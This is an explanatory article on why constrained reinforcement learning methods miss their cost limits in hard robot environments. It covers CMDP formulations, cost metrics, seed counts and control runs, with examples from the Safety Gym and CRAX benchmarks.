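# Why safe reinforcement learning methods can fail to satisfy constraints in hard environments, and how to diagnose it

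## Constrained reinforcement learning and the ways it can fail

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the condition that the program keep a separate measure of danger or damage below a limit. Researchers have developed several families of algorithms for this, and many work reasonably well on simple simulated tasks. In harder environments, they often exceed the limit or stay under it by barely doing the task. The cause varies and can rarely be identified from a bad score at the end of training.

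In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to cross a floor to a marked spot, and circles on the floor mark hazard zones. The robot and its control program together are the agent. Many times a second, the agent reads its sensors and picks an action, such as turning or pushing forward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that links readings to actions. The agent receives a reward at each step, a little for getting closer to the spot and more for arriving. An episode is one attempt, from the start until time runs out, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The policy is close to random at first, and the agent learns which actions bring reward by trying them, which is called exploration. Learning and safety first conflict during exploration, because a robot that has never entered a hazard zone has no data from which to learn to avoid one.

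*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) turned scenes much like this one into Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments with robots, goals and hazards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that runs eight related tasks at three levels of difficulty on graphics processors, fast enough to repeat each experiment many times.

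### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a), and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a), which the environment reports alongside the reward, and a cost limit d. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

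maximise J_r(π) = E_π[Σ_t r_t]  subject to  J_c(π) = E_π[Σ_t c_t] ≤ d,

where E_π is the average over the episodes that π produces. Many papers multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, with a discount factor γ just below 1, so that distant events count for less. Some problems have several costs, each with its own limit.

In Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of d = 25, so their robots could take an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The limit applies to the average total cost and does not forbid any particular act. A policy that meets it is feasible. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) state the easily overlooked assumption that at least one feasible policy exists. If the floor is so crowded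 that every route has a cost above 25, no algorithm can meet the limit.

A simpler method is to subtract points for hazards from the reward and train on the difference. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty weight from a safety requirement before training. The weight that yields at most 25 hazard steps per crossing depends on the floor, the robot's body and how much the short cuts are worth. If the weight is too low, the robot learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too high, the robot may learn nothing. Even the right fixed weight gives no control over what the robot does during training.

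Tomilin and colleagues tested a baseline that subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 in every task. On the easiest version of Point Goal, where a simple robot visits a series of targets, the baseline's final cost was 10.2, far below the limit of 25, and it earned about a fifth less reward than a constrained method whose cost was just under the limit. On the easiest version of Point Push, where the robot pushes a block to a target, the same baseline had a cost of 150.8, about six times the limit.

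Safety requirements also tend to have a threshold, below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit on cost can express this threshold directly, whereas a penalty applies to every hazard step, including those the designer was willing to accept.

A constraint gives no protection against harms that the cost function leaves out. The Level 1 Goal environment in Safety Gym contains a fragile vase, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it, so a policy that smashes the vase in every episode can still satisfy the constraints. Critics therefore argue that constrained reinforcement learning moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that somebody still has to specify the cost, but they expect a rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling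 one kind of widget.

### Limits on averages, on bad episodes and on single steps

The CMDP above limits the average number of hazard steps per crossing, so individual crossings can exceed the limit. Suppose the robot can take a short route with 50 hazard steps or a long one with none, and the short route earns more reward. With d = 25, the robot does best by tossing a fair coin before each crossing to choose the route. Randomised policies like this are normal in CMDPs, because a mixture of routes can meet the limit exactly when no single route does. But if the designer meant that no crossing should have more than 25 hazard steps, this policy breaks that rule half the time.

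Other formulations suit different intentions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes cumulative constraints, which limit a total or a mean, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at each time step. A chance constraint is a cumulative constraint that limits the probability that an episode exceeds its budget. A constraint on conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, limits the average over the worst share of cases. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it mainly to reward but notes that it would also work for an additional cost. The table compares the coin-tosser with a steadier robot that spends exactly 25 steps in hazards on every crossing. C is the total cost of one episode.

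| Limit on | Condition | Steady robot | Coin-tossing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | meets it (25) | meets it (25) |
| Probability of exceeding the budget | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1 | meets it (0) | breaks it (0.5) |
| Worst tenth of episodes | average C over the worst 10% ≤ 25 | meets it (25) | breaks it (50) |
| Every single step | c_t = 0 at every t | breaks it | breaks it |

Limits on every step suit cases where one violation does lasting damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot arm and the dose of a drug as examples. The budget also has a strict version, P(C ≤ d) = 1, which every episode must meet. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that this formulation takes no expectation over cost.

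*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows how the formulations are related. One result is useful for interpreting benchmark scores. The probability that the robot enters a hazard during an episode is never larger than the expected number of steps it spends in one. A limit of d = 0.05 on expected hazard steps therefore keeps the probability of entering a hazard on a crossing to at most one in twenty. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, since a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway. An algorithm that keeps the expected cost at 25 therefore satisfies the CMDP's constraint even if the robot enters a hazard on every crossing, in which case the fault lies in the choice of constraint. Wachi and colleagues also note that stricter formulations usually leave less reward.

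### The multiplier, the cost critic and the families of methods

Most algorithms have to turn the constrained problem into something that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The commonest device is the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into the objective with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the problem reduces to ordinary training on the reward r − λc. The designer no longer has to choose λ, because the algorithm adjusts it by λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d), where α is a small step size, and never lets it fall below zero. If the robot's cost is 40, the limit 25 and α = 0.01, then λ rises by 0.15 and hazards are penalised more heavily. Once the cost drops below 25, λ falls again. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price, and a high λ at the end of training means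 that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to stay within the limit. For a small floor with known dynamics, a linear programme can solve the CMDP exactly. There is much less assurance with neural networks. Wachi and colleagues list no guarantee of optimality or safety for the widely used multiplier algorithms in their table of methods.

The multiplier responds only to the cost of whole episodes, which does not show which actions caused that cost. For example, a robot may enter a hazard twenty steps after turning towards it. Many algorithms therefore train a cost critic, a second neural network that estimates how much cost will follow from a given state, V_c(s), or from a given action in that state, Q_c(s, a). The difference Q_c − V_c indicates whether an action is more or less costly than the policy's usual behaviour there. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues,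 2022) defines this difference as the cost advantage. The critic learns from the same experience as the policy, so its estimates are unreliable in states the agent has rarely visited. If it attributes cost to the wrong actions, the multiplier can rise correctly and still only push the policy harder in a useless direction.

Constrained algorithms differ mainly in how they use the cost. Most of those below build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that does not account for costs.

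- Multiplier methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian, train on r − λc and adjust λ as they go.
- Trust-region methods, such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and FOCOPS, keep each new policy close to the last one and take the cost limit into account when they choose the step.
- Penalty methods, such as P3O, charge for violations and raise the charge while the violations last.
- Switching methods, such as CRPO, improve reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and otherwise reduce cost.
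- State-augmentation methods, such as Sauté, add the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes.

### Four outcomes behind "safe" and "unsafe"

Benchmark tables usually report a final reward, a final cost and whether the cost is below d. This is too coarse for diagnosis, because runs with the same pass or fail result can be in quite different situations.

Sometimes the final policy violates the constraint. When Ray and colleagues ran CPO on the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, it removed on average only about two fifths of the excess cost that unconstrained PPO incurred. CPO learned the tasks well enough to keep 78% of PPO's return, but it did not satisfy the constraint.

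A method can also violate constraints during training and still produce a final policy that respects them. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point to a whole group of such methods. Tomilin and colleagues saw this on Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to move forward under a speed limit. They trained four constrained methods on the easiest level, and all four finished within the constraint budget. Three had exceeded it earlier in training, and P3O's excess, averaged over the whole of training, was larger than the budget itself. Whether this counts as failure depends on where the training takes place, because violations in a simulator use up computing time, while violations by a real robot among people are what the constraint was meant to prevent.

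On that task, only FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, and it earned a reward of 228 where PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443. An overcautious policy like this one meets the limit by giving up most of the reward it could have earned within it. In the Safety Gym environments with Doggo, a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the limit but had an average return of 0.0 on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. Scoring rules can hide this outcome. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that satisfies the constraints above every agent that does not. This is defensible for safety work, but it ranks a robot that never moves above one that crosses the floor every time and slightly exceeds the limit with a cost of 26. Low reward alone does not prove overcaution, though. It should be compared with the reward of the best feasible policy, which may also be low on a crowded floor.

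A constrained method can meet a cost limit that was never binding, meaning that the best policy would have met it anyway. Unconstrained PPO, which ignores costs, stays under the limit of 25 on two of the eight easiest CRAX tasks, with costs of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. Passing these tasks is therefore no evidence that a constrained method can handle constraints. But when Tomilin and colleagues trained a different unconstrained algorithm, soft actor-critic, on Humanoid Height, it exceeded the limit. A limit that does not bind for one learner may bind for another that finds other ways to earn reward, so a single unconstrained run tests the limit only for that learner.

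### What "hard" can mean

Papers use "hard environment" for several properties, and each of them strains a different part of the machinery.

The most visible source of difficulty is the density of hazards. Safety Gym's Level 0 has no unsafe elements, Level 1 has some and Level 2 is crowded with them. In CRAX's Walker Pathway, a two-legged walker has to place its feet between hazard zones, and the largest gap between zones shrinks from six metres to two. More hazards give the agent more ways to incur cost and fewer safe routes to find.

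The robot's body also affects how hard the problem is. A simple point robot has two controls, whereas Doggo has twelve and the CRAX humanoid has seventeen. Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods earned a worthwhile return within the limit in several of the point-robot environments, and that unconstrained algorithms taught Doggo to walk. But the constrained methods could not teach Doggo to walk and respect the limit at the same time. This failure could not have been predicted from either difficulty alone, which is a good reason to test for each separately before blaming an algorithm.

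Longer horizons lengthen the delay between an action and its consequences. With γ = 0.99, the CRAX default, a hazard 300 steps away has about 5% of its full weight in the cost critic's target. Delays can be much longer in real systems; Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention delays of months in advertising and drug treatment. Episode length also affects how strict the cost limit d is. CRAX allows a total cost of 25 per episode in both Reach, which has 200 steps, and Push, which has 2,000, so the average cost allowed per step is ten times smaller in Push.

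Under partial observation, the agent cannot see everything that matters. A physical robot may be unable to measure wear in its motors, and a forward-facing camera does not show hazards behind it. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual sensor readings with small camera images, the constrained methods earned less reward on three navigation tasks and had more trouble staying within the limit. On the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy, not even unconstrained PPO. Those five failures were due to perception or control, so changing the constraint handling would not have fixed them.

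Finally, the designer can tighten the limit without changing the floor or the robot. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with d set to 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each limit, but lowering d from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising d from 25 to 35 increased it. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero may ruin the reward altogether. Tightening the limit can eventually leave no feasible policy, and the limit at which this happens depends on the environment and the robot, not on the algorithm.

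## Measuring what failed: costs, averages and random seeds

Reinforcement learning software usually logs the average reward and cost of recent episodes at regular intervals. To describe a failure precisely from such a log, one has to specify which quantity exceeded its limit, when in training and by how much it did so, and which episodes and training runs were averaged. It helps to store the cost of every step and the length of every episode, because these can't be recovered from the averages later.

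### The cost of the final policy

The final episode cost is the total cost of an episode, averaged over many episodes of the finished policy. It estimates J_c(π) directly, but some details of how costs are recorded can still change whether the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

Discounting can make an algorithm appear to violate a constraint that it satisfies. Suppose a robot touches a hazard at every tenth step of a 1,000-step episode, at a cost of 1 each time. The plain sum of its costs is 100, four times a limit of 25. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum from the start of the episode is only about 10, which is below the limit. An algorithm that constrains the discounted sum would therefore satisfy its constraint, even though a log of plain sums would show a fourfold violation. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounting and report plain sums, but their multiplier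 and penalty updates use the limit per step (d divided by the episode length), which largely avoids the mismatch.

A policy's measured cost can also depend on whether the episodes come from training or evaluation, because many researchers switch off random exploratory actions for evaluation. Tomilin and colleagues describe their scores in one place as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but in an appendix as sums from training episodes. The difference could matter for a cost of 25.3, though it hardly matters for a cost of 300.

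Short episodes can make a method's total cost per episode look better than its behavior warrants. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports an example from a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit and an episode can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian, a multiplier method, had lower episode costs than a rival method, but its episodes were also much shorter, and within them it stayed above the speed limit for longer unbroken stretches.

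### Bad episodes behind a good average

Suppose a robot completes 90% of its crossings without touching a hazard and spends 250 steps in hazards in each of the other 10%. Its mean cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, so it meets a limit of 25, but no crossing has a cost near 25. A designer who sees only the mean will probably imagine a robot that occasionally clips the edge of a hazard.

The mean is also hard to measure for a robot like this. Its episode costs have a standard deviation of 75, so an average over 128 episodes has a standard error of 75/√128, or about 6.6. Repeated evaluations of the same policy would mostly give means between 12 and 38. With only ten test episodes, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no bad crossing and reporting a cost of zero.

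Eckel and colleagues reported a similar case when they tested CPO on a Point Goal task from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with three seeds and ten test episodes per trained policy. The mean cost was 42.6, and the mean over the worst half of the episodes was 85.2. Since the second figure is exactly twice the first, the other half must have had zero cost. CPO therefore met the limit of 25 in half the episodes and averaged more than three times that in the rest, which is a different problem from a policy with a cost of 43 in every episode.

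A method can also meet a cost limit on average while exceeding it in individual episodes. The same researchers built Circle2D, a small test in which a point earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circular cost region. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the second-hardest version, CPO met the limit with a mean cost of 4.94, but its worst half of episodes averaged 6.35. Reporting the share of episodes above the limit, or the mean cost of the worst tenth, adds one line to a table and reveals both kinds of case.

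Some averages hide more than the mean does. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduces a multiplier method of that name, compares it with eleven others, and reports final costs as interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This is sensible for reward, because one unusual run can't distort the result, but for cost the unusual run may be the one that matters. If nine out of ten training runs ended with a cost of 0 and the other ended with a cost of 250, the interquartile mean would be 0.

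### What a clean test record can prove

Even a test without a single violation leaves room for a policy that sometimes fails. Let p be the true probability that an episode exceeds the limit, and suppose that n independent test episodes contain no violation. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

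(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 128, the number of evaluation episodes in CRAX, the bound is 3/128, or about 2.3%. A robot that breaks the limit in one episode out of 43 could still complete 128 episodes without a violation. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

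Tomilin and colleagues report mean costs, not the number of episodes that violated the constraint, so readers can't calculate such a bound from their tables. The calculation shows only the strongest bound that 128 episodes could support. It also assumes that the test floors come from the same distribution as the floors the robot will meet later, so an absence of violations on sparse floors is not evidence of safety on crowded ones.

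### Violations during training

Final cost leaves out the costs incurred earlier in training. Ray and colleagues therefore add the cost rate ρ_c, the sum of all costs during training divided by the total number of steps. They argue that such a measure should cover everything the agent did, including its exploration, not only its behaviour in separate tests.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures safety during training by the cost rate ρ_c, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. The paper calls this choice potentially controversial but defends it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and unlike total cost, the rate can be compared between training runs of different lengths. It also shows whether training met the constraint on average. If T is the average episode length and d is the cost limit per episode, the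 average training episode met the limit whenever ρ_c T ≤ d. For 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can have a low cost rate despite high costs early in training. They also acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady run, even though the unstable run is clearly less desirable.

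Their defence of counting all costs, rather than only those above the limit, is easier to dispute. They say that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, but they also argue for constraints because safety has a threshold. If it does, costs below the limit should not count against an algorithm. The better measure depends on the use. Someone training a robot among real vases will care about every broken vase, while someone studying whether an algorithm respects its limit will want only the excess.

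Tomilin and colleagues measure the excess with what they call cumulative violation:

CumViol = 1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt,

where Ĉ(t) is the mean episode cost after t training steps and the integral runs over the whole of training, from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0 means that the mean cost never exceeded the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. Costs below d cannot cancel out costs above it, as they can in the cost rate.

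Belouadah and colleagues instead count epochs, where an epoch is one round of collecting experience and updating the policy. Violation frequency is the share of epochs, after the first 30% of training, in which the mean cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the mean cost is back within the limit.

The table applies these measures to four invented training runs of 100 epochs each, with 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25.

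| Mean episode cost in each epoch | Final cost | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | Violation frequency | Time to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0% | no violation |
| Alternates between 0 and 50 | 0 or 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 epoch |
| 100 for 25 epochs, then 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.75 | 0% | 25 epochs |
| 0 for 75 epochs, then 100 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.75 | 36% | never recovers |

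All four runs have the same cost rate and just meet the condition ρ_c T ≤ d. Cumulative violation distinguishes the steady run from the others but gives the same score to the run that learned to be safe and the run that collapsed at the end. Violation frequency separates those two, but it gives a perfect score to a robot that spent the first quarter of its training at four times the limit, which may be acceptable in a simulator. It also treats a cost of 25.1 like a cost of 100. Time to safety is undefined for a violation that is still going on when training stops, so a paper that averages it over completed recoveries can leave out the worst runs.

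The three measures of excess in the table are calculated from each epoch's mean cost. The robot that incurs a cost of 250 on every tenth crossing would therefore meet the limit in every epoch, apart from sampling noise, and could look like the steady run in the first row.

The choice of measure can determine which algorithm looks best. Tomilin and colleagues measured four methods on the easiest level of each task by cumulative violation and by reward efficiency, which is the area under the reward curve relative to the best final reward. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPOPID, a related multiplier method. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. But P3O had the highest cumulative violation on every task where violations occurred, except Point Circle. PPOPID had lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian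 on every task where either exceeded the limit, although the two finished with similar results.

Belouadah and colleagues also found that methods can rank differently on number of violations and recovery time, the two measures that CSPO's inventors chose. When a four-legged robot had to run below a speed limit, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian had almost the same number of violations, about 122 each, but CSPO recovered in about 5 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 14. On the humanoid version of the task, CUP had the fewest violations, 36 against 101 for CSPO, while APPO recovered fastest.

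They also define reward preservation, the return after a recovery divided by the return before the violation. It shows whether an agent got back within the limit by giving up the task. The ratio is misleading when returns are negative, because a value below 1 then indicates an improvement. Returns were negative for one method on their Car Button task.

### Long violations and brief ones

None of these measures distinguishes a robot that sits in a hazard for 20 steps from one that brushes against hazards 20 times. Eckel and colleagues propose one that does, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over part of training, usually a third. They can also restrict the average to the worst batches.

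On the hardest version of Circle2D, CPO had a cost rate of 0.11, and so did WCSAC, a method that constrains the worst episodes instead of the mean. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO mostly explored the edge of the cost region, while WCSAC still made long excursions into it.

A policy that consistently violates the constraint can also have a low EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest value in the later stages of the same task, about 0.19, because it had learned to drive straight through the cost region by the shortest route. That route takes nine of the 50 steps, for a final cost of 9 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, where such a policy shows up as a steady cost above the limit.

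On the Point Circle task from Safety-Gymnasium, TRPO-Lagrangian's exploration was judged more dangerous than SAC-Lagrangian's because its longest violations were much longer. But SAC-Lagrangian incurred a cost on 33% of its training steps, compared with 17% for TRPO-Lagrangian, and its final policy had a cost of 182, compared with 75. Calling SAC-Lagrangian the safer explorer makes sense only if the length of a violation matters far more than the number of violations. That might be true of exposure to heat or radiation, but in a collision the first contact may do all the damage.

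The comparison also used unequal batch sizes. On this task, TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The maximum over 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value of a single episode, even if both methods behave identically. Unequal batch sizes don't explain the result for CPO and WCSAC, because CPO had the larger batches and still scored lower. Comparing EMCC across batches of equal size would avoid this problem.

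### A pass mark and the size of the miss

PPOPID adjusts λ with a controller that responds to the current excess cost and its trend as well as the accumulated excess. Tomilin and colleagues call a method safe on a task if its mean cost is below 25. At Level 2, the middle difficulty, PPOPID was safe on four of eight tasks. Its mean costs on the other four were 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5.

The baseline that subtracts the cost from the reward was safe on three of the eight tasks. The two methods' pass rates, 50% and 38%, look fairly similar, but the baseline's costs on the tasks it failed ranged from 33.8 to 333.0.

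Ray and colleagues use a measure that keeps the size of the miss. They divide a method's excess cost by the excess of unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c of PPO − d).

A value of 0 means the method met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO, which ignores costs. On the Level 2 tasks they failed, PPOPID's values are at most about 0.02 and the baseline's range from 0.32 to 0.93. The measure becomes unreliable when PPO barely exceeds the limit, because the denominator is then close to zero.

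A strict pass mark can also hide how much reward a method gives up to pass. On Reacher Reach at Level 2, where a robot arm has to touch a target without crossing hazards, PPO-Lagrangian passed with a cost of 24.9 and a reward of 66.6. PPOPID failed with a cost of 26.1 and a reward of 129.9. The verdict depends on a difference of 1.2 in cost and doesn't reflect that PPOPID earned nearly twice the reward. Rounding can matter too. CRPO's listed cost on the easiest Point Push task was 25.0, and the summary counts it as unsafe, although the standard constraint allows a cost of exactly 25.

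Applying the limit strictly has some merit, because a limit that can be exceeded by one or two is not much of a limit. All four of PPOPID's near misses were above the limit, which may indicate a small bias and not just noise. A designer could probably correct a small bias by training with a limit of 23, but a cost of 333 needs a different explanation and a different remedy. Ray and colleagues also allow some leeway, since they ask for an average violation of zero "or within noise of zero". How much noise to allow for depends on the number of training runs.

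### How many seeds are enough

A seed fixes the random numbers used in one training run, such as those used to set the neural networks' starting weights and choose the agent's exploratory actions. Runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different policies. Running more test episodes measures one trained policy more precisely, but doesn't show what another training run would produce.

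Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task, then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval around the mean would have been with fewer seeds. They averaged the interval's half-width, as a percentage of the mean, over the algorithms and over reward and cost. The half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank only slowly with more seeds. On Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground, it was 382% with two seeds.

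These figures mix reward with cost, so they are only a rough guide to either. Still, a half-width of 40% around a mean cost of 25 covers 15 to 35. Three seeds will often be too few to show whether a method's cost is above or below the limit, let alone which of two methods is safer. In Tomilin and colleagues' training curves, for example, which use three seeds, the methods' confidence bands overlap for most of training.

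A narrow interval doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. A researcher who stopped at three would have had no warning, because the interval was calculated from those same three runs.

The number of seeds needed also varies by task. With the ten seeds that Tomilin and colleagues used for their main results, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. They attribute the wide intervals on the hardest tasks to runs in which the agent fails to learn anything useful. The results then fall into two groups and the mean may describe neither, so a plot with one dot per seed is more informative.

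If similar widths hold at Level 2, PPOPID's costs of 25.3 on Point Goal and 25.2 on Point Push are indistinguishable from 25. A similar case appears in Belouadah and colleagues' results on their Car Goal task. With five seeds, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than CSPO but had a cost of 26.8 against a limit of 25. They treat costs above the limit as poor performance, but the 95% interval for this cost is 26.8 ± 2.0, which includes 25.

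A study can also use small samples for some results and larger ones for others. Tomilin and colleagues tested their algorithms' settings with three seeds, on tasks that included Reacher Reach and Point Push. On Point Push, Sauté had a cost of 48.4 in the three-seed test and 244.3 in the ten-seed results, with the same listed settings and length of training. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 56.8 with three seeds and 100.2 with ten. All five methods that appear in both sets scored lower on Reacher Reach with three seeds, so chance may not fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a conclusion drawn from one set might not hold in the other.

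The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to training runs, but the approximation 3/n is too crude for so few seeds. If all ten seeds end within the limit, the probability p that a future training run ends above it could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which is the solution of (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. With three seeds, the bound is 63%.

On the easiest Humanoid Velocity task, P3O exceeded the cost limit during training, but its final mean cost, 19.3 over ten seeds, was within it. The published numbers do not show what share of final episodes exceeded the limit. The final mean is enough to rule out the possibility that no policy can meet the limit on this task, but it does not explain the overshoot during training.

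## Control runs: can the task be learned, and can the limit be met?

On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's final policy met the limit, which proved that the limit could be met. For most failures, researchers have no such proof. If a robot finishes training at four times its limit, or meets the limit by standing still, the safety method may be at fault. But it may also be that no method could learn the task with that body and those sensors, or that the limit leaves almost no reward to earn. Researchers can tell these apart by retraining the agent without the constraint, without the hazards, on cost alone, and with a range of limits.

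None of these control runs can show that a reward or cost is unattainable, because more training, other settings or another algorithm might have succeeded where a run failed. A trained policy shows only that its own reward and cost are attainable. The best attainable reward is therefore at least that of the best policy found so far, and the lowest attainable cost is at most the lowest found so far. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, accordingly measure learning speed by adding up the reward an agent loses before it converges, compared with the best policy that any of their algorithms reached. If somebody later finds a better policy, all the earlier scores get worse. They didn't use the true optimum because no algorithm might ever reach it.

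### Training without the constraint

The simplest control run removes the cost from the agent's objective and changes nothing else. With a multiplier method, this means fixing λ at zero in the same program and keeping the networks, settings and number of steps the same. A different implementation of PPO would introduce other differences. The run should still record cost, because interpreting it requires both reward and cost.

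If the agent doesn't learn the task even without the constraint, a better safety method won't help. In experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, for example, no method learned five of the CRAX tasks from camera images. On a sixth, Point Push, no method learned to push the block when the camera was outside the robot instead of mounted on it. PPO learned all eight tasks from ordinary sensor readings, so the rewards and the robots' bodies did not cause these failures.

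It is less clear why the images were so hard to learn from. Each observation was a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and a walking robot needs velocity information to keep its balance. The camera agents also had a different policy network, so the images may not be the only cause. Giving the agent several consecutive frames would test the first explanation. These five tasks can't be used to compare safety methods until an unconstrained agent can learn them, because a low cost may only mean that the robot hardly moves.

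If the agent learns the task but exceeds the limit, the limit is binding for that learner, and the body, sensors and training time are good enough for the task. The clearest case is the Doggo robot, which learned to walk under PPO and TRPO, two algorithms that ignore costs, but not under PPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues trained it for 100 million steps, ten times as many as their simpler robots. On a scale where PPO's return is 1, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.0, TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05 and CPO 0.55. CPO's excess cost was slightly larger than PPO's, so it gave up reward without improving safety.

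The unconstrained runs rule out weak legs, missing sensors and too little training as reasons Doggo couldn't walk, but they don't show that a good safe policy exists. The two Lagrangian methods earned returns of 0.35 and 0.57 with the point robot in the same kinds of environments, which suggests that these environments have usable safe routes, though a four-legged robot may need more room to turn. The unconstrained runs also don't show how the constraint prevented learning. One possible cause is too little exploration.

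If the unconstrained agent learns the task and stays within the limit, the limit isn't binding for that learner. The run also yields a feasible policy with a known reward, which every constrained method ought to match. PPO, which ignores safety, did this on two CRAX tasks. One was the easiest Humanoid Height task, where a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, and PPO earned a reward of 5,230 there. Tomilin and colleagues therefore list PPO's result as the best safe one in their summary. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793 at a cost of 6.4. A conflict between reward and safety can't explain that difference, because PPO's policy satisfies the same constraint.

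PPO-Lagrangian's result is also strange given how the algorithm works. Its multiplier, λ, starts at zero and rises only when cost is too high. Tomilin and colleagues report that none of the four constrained methods they tracked exceeded the limit on this task during training, so λ should have stayed at zero and PPO-Lagrangian should have trained exactly like PPO. One possible explanation is that the training curves average ten seeds, so a few seeds may have exceeded the limit without raising the average above it. Another is that some episodes ended early. The update compares the cost per step with 25/1,000 = 0.025, so an episode that ends after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 has a rate of 0.05 and would raise λ, although its total is well within the limit.

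A run of PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of, say, 10,000 would help identify the cause. If its reward rises to PPO's level, the multiplier caused the lower reward. Otherwise, some other difference between the two programs caused it.

On the easiest Walker Pathway task, FOCOPS earned 877, while PPO earned 8,262 and PPO-Lagrangian 8,974, all within the limit. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit during training, so its safety mechanism had nothing to correct. The failure more likely comes from the way FOCOPS updates its policy, or from its settings. Without this check, it would look like excessive caution in a table of constrained results.

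An unconstrained run doesn't give an upper limit on reward either. At Level 2 of Point Goal, PPO got a reward of 30.0 with a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS got a reward of 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. Removing a constraint cannot lower the best attainable reward, so PPO must have fallen far short of it. A designer who had run only PPO would have set the constrained agent's reward target much too low.

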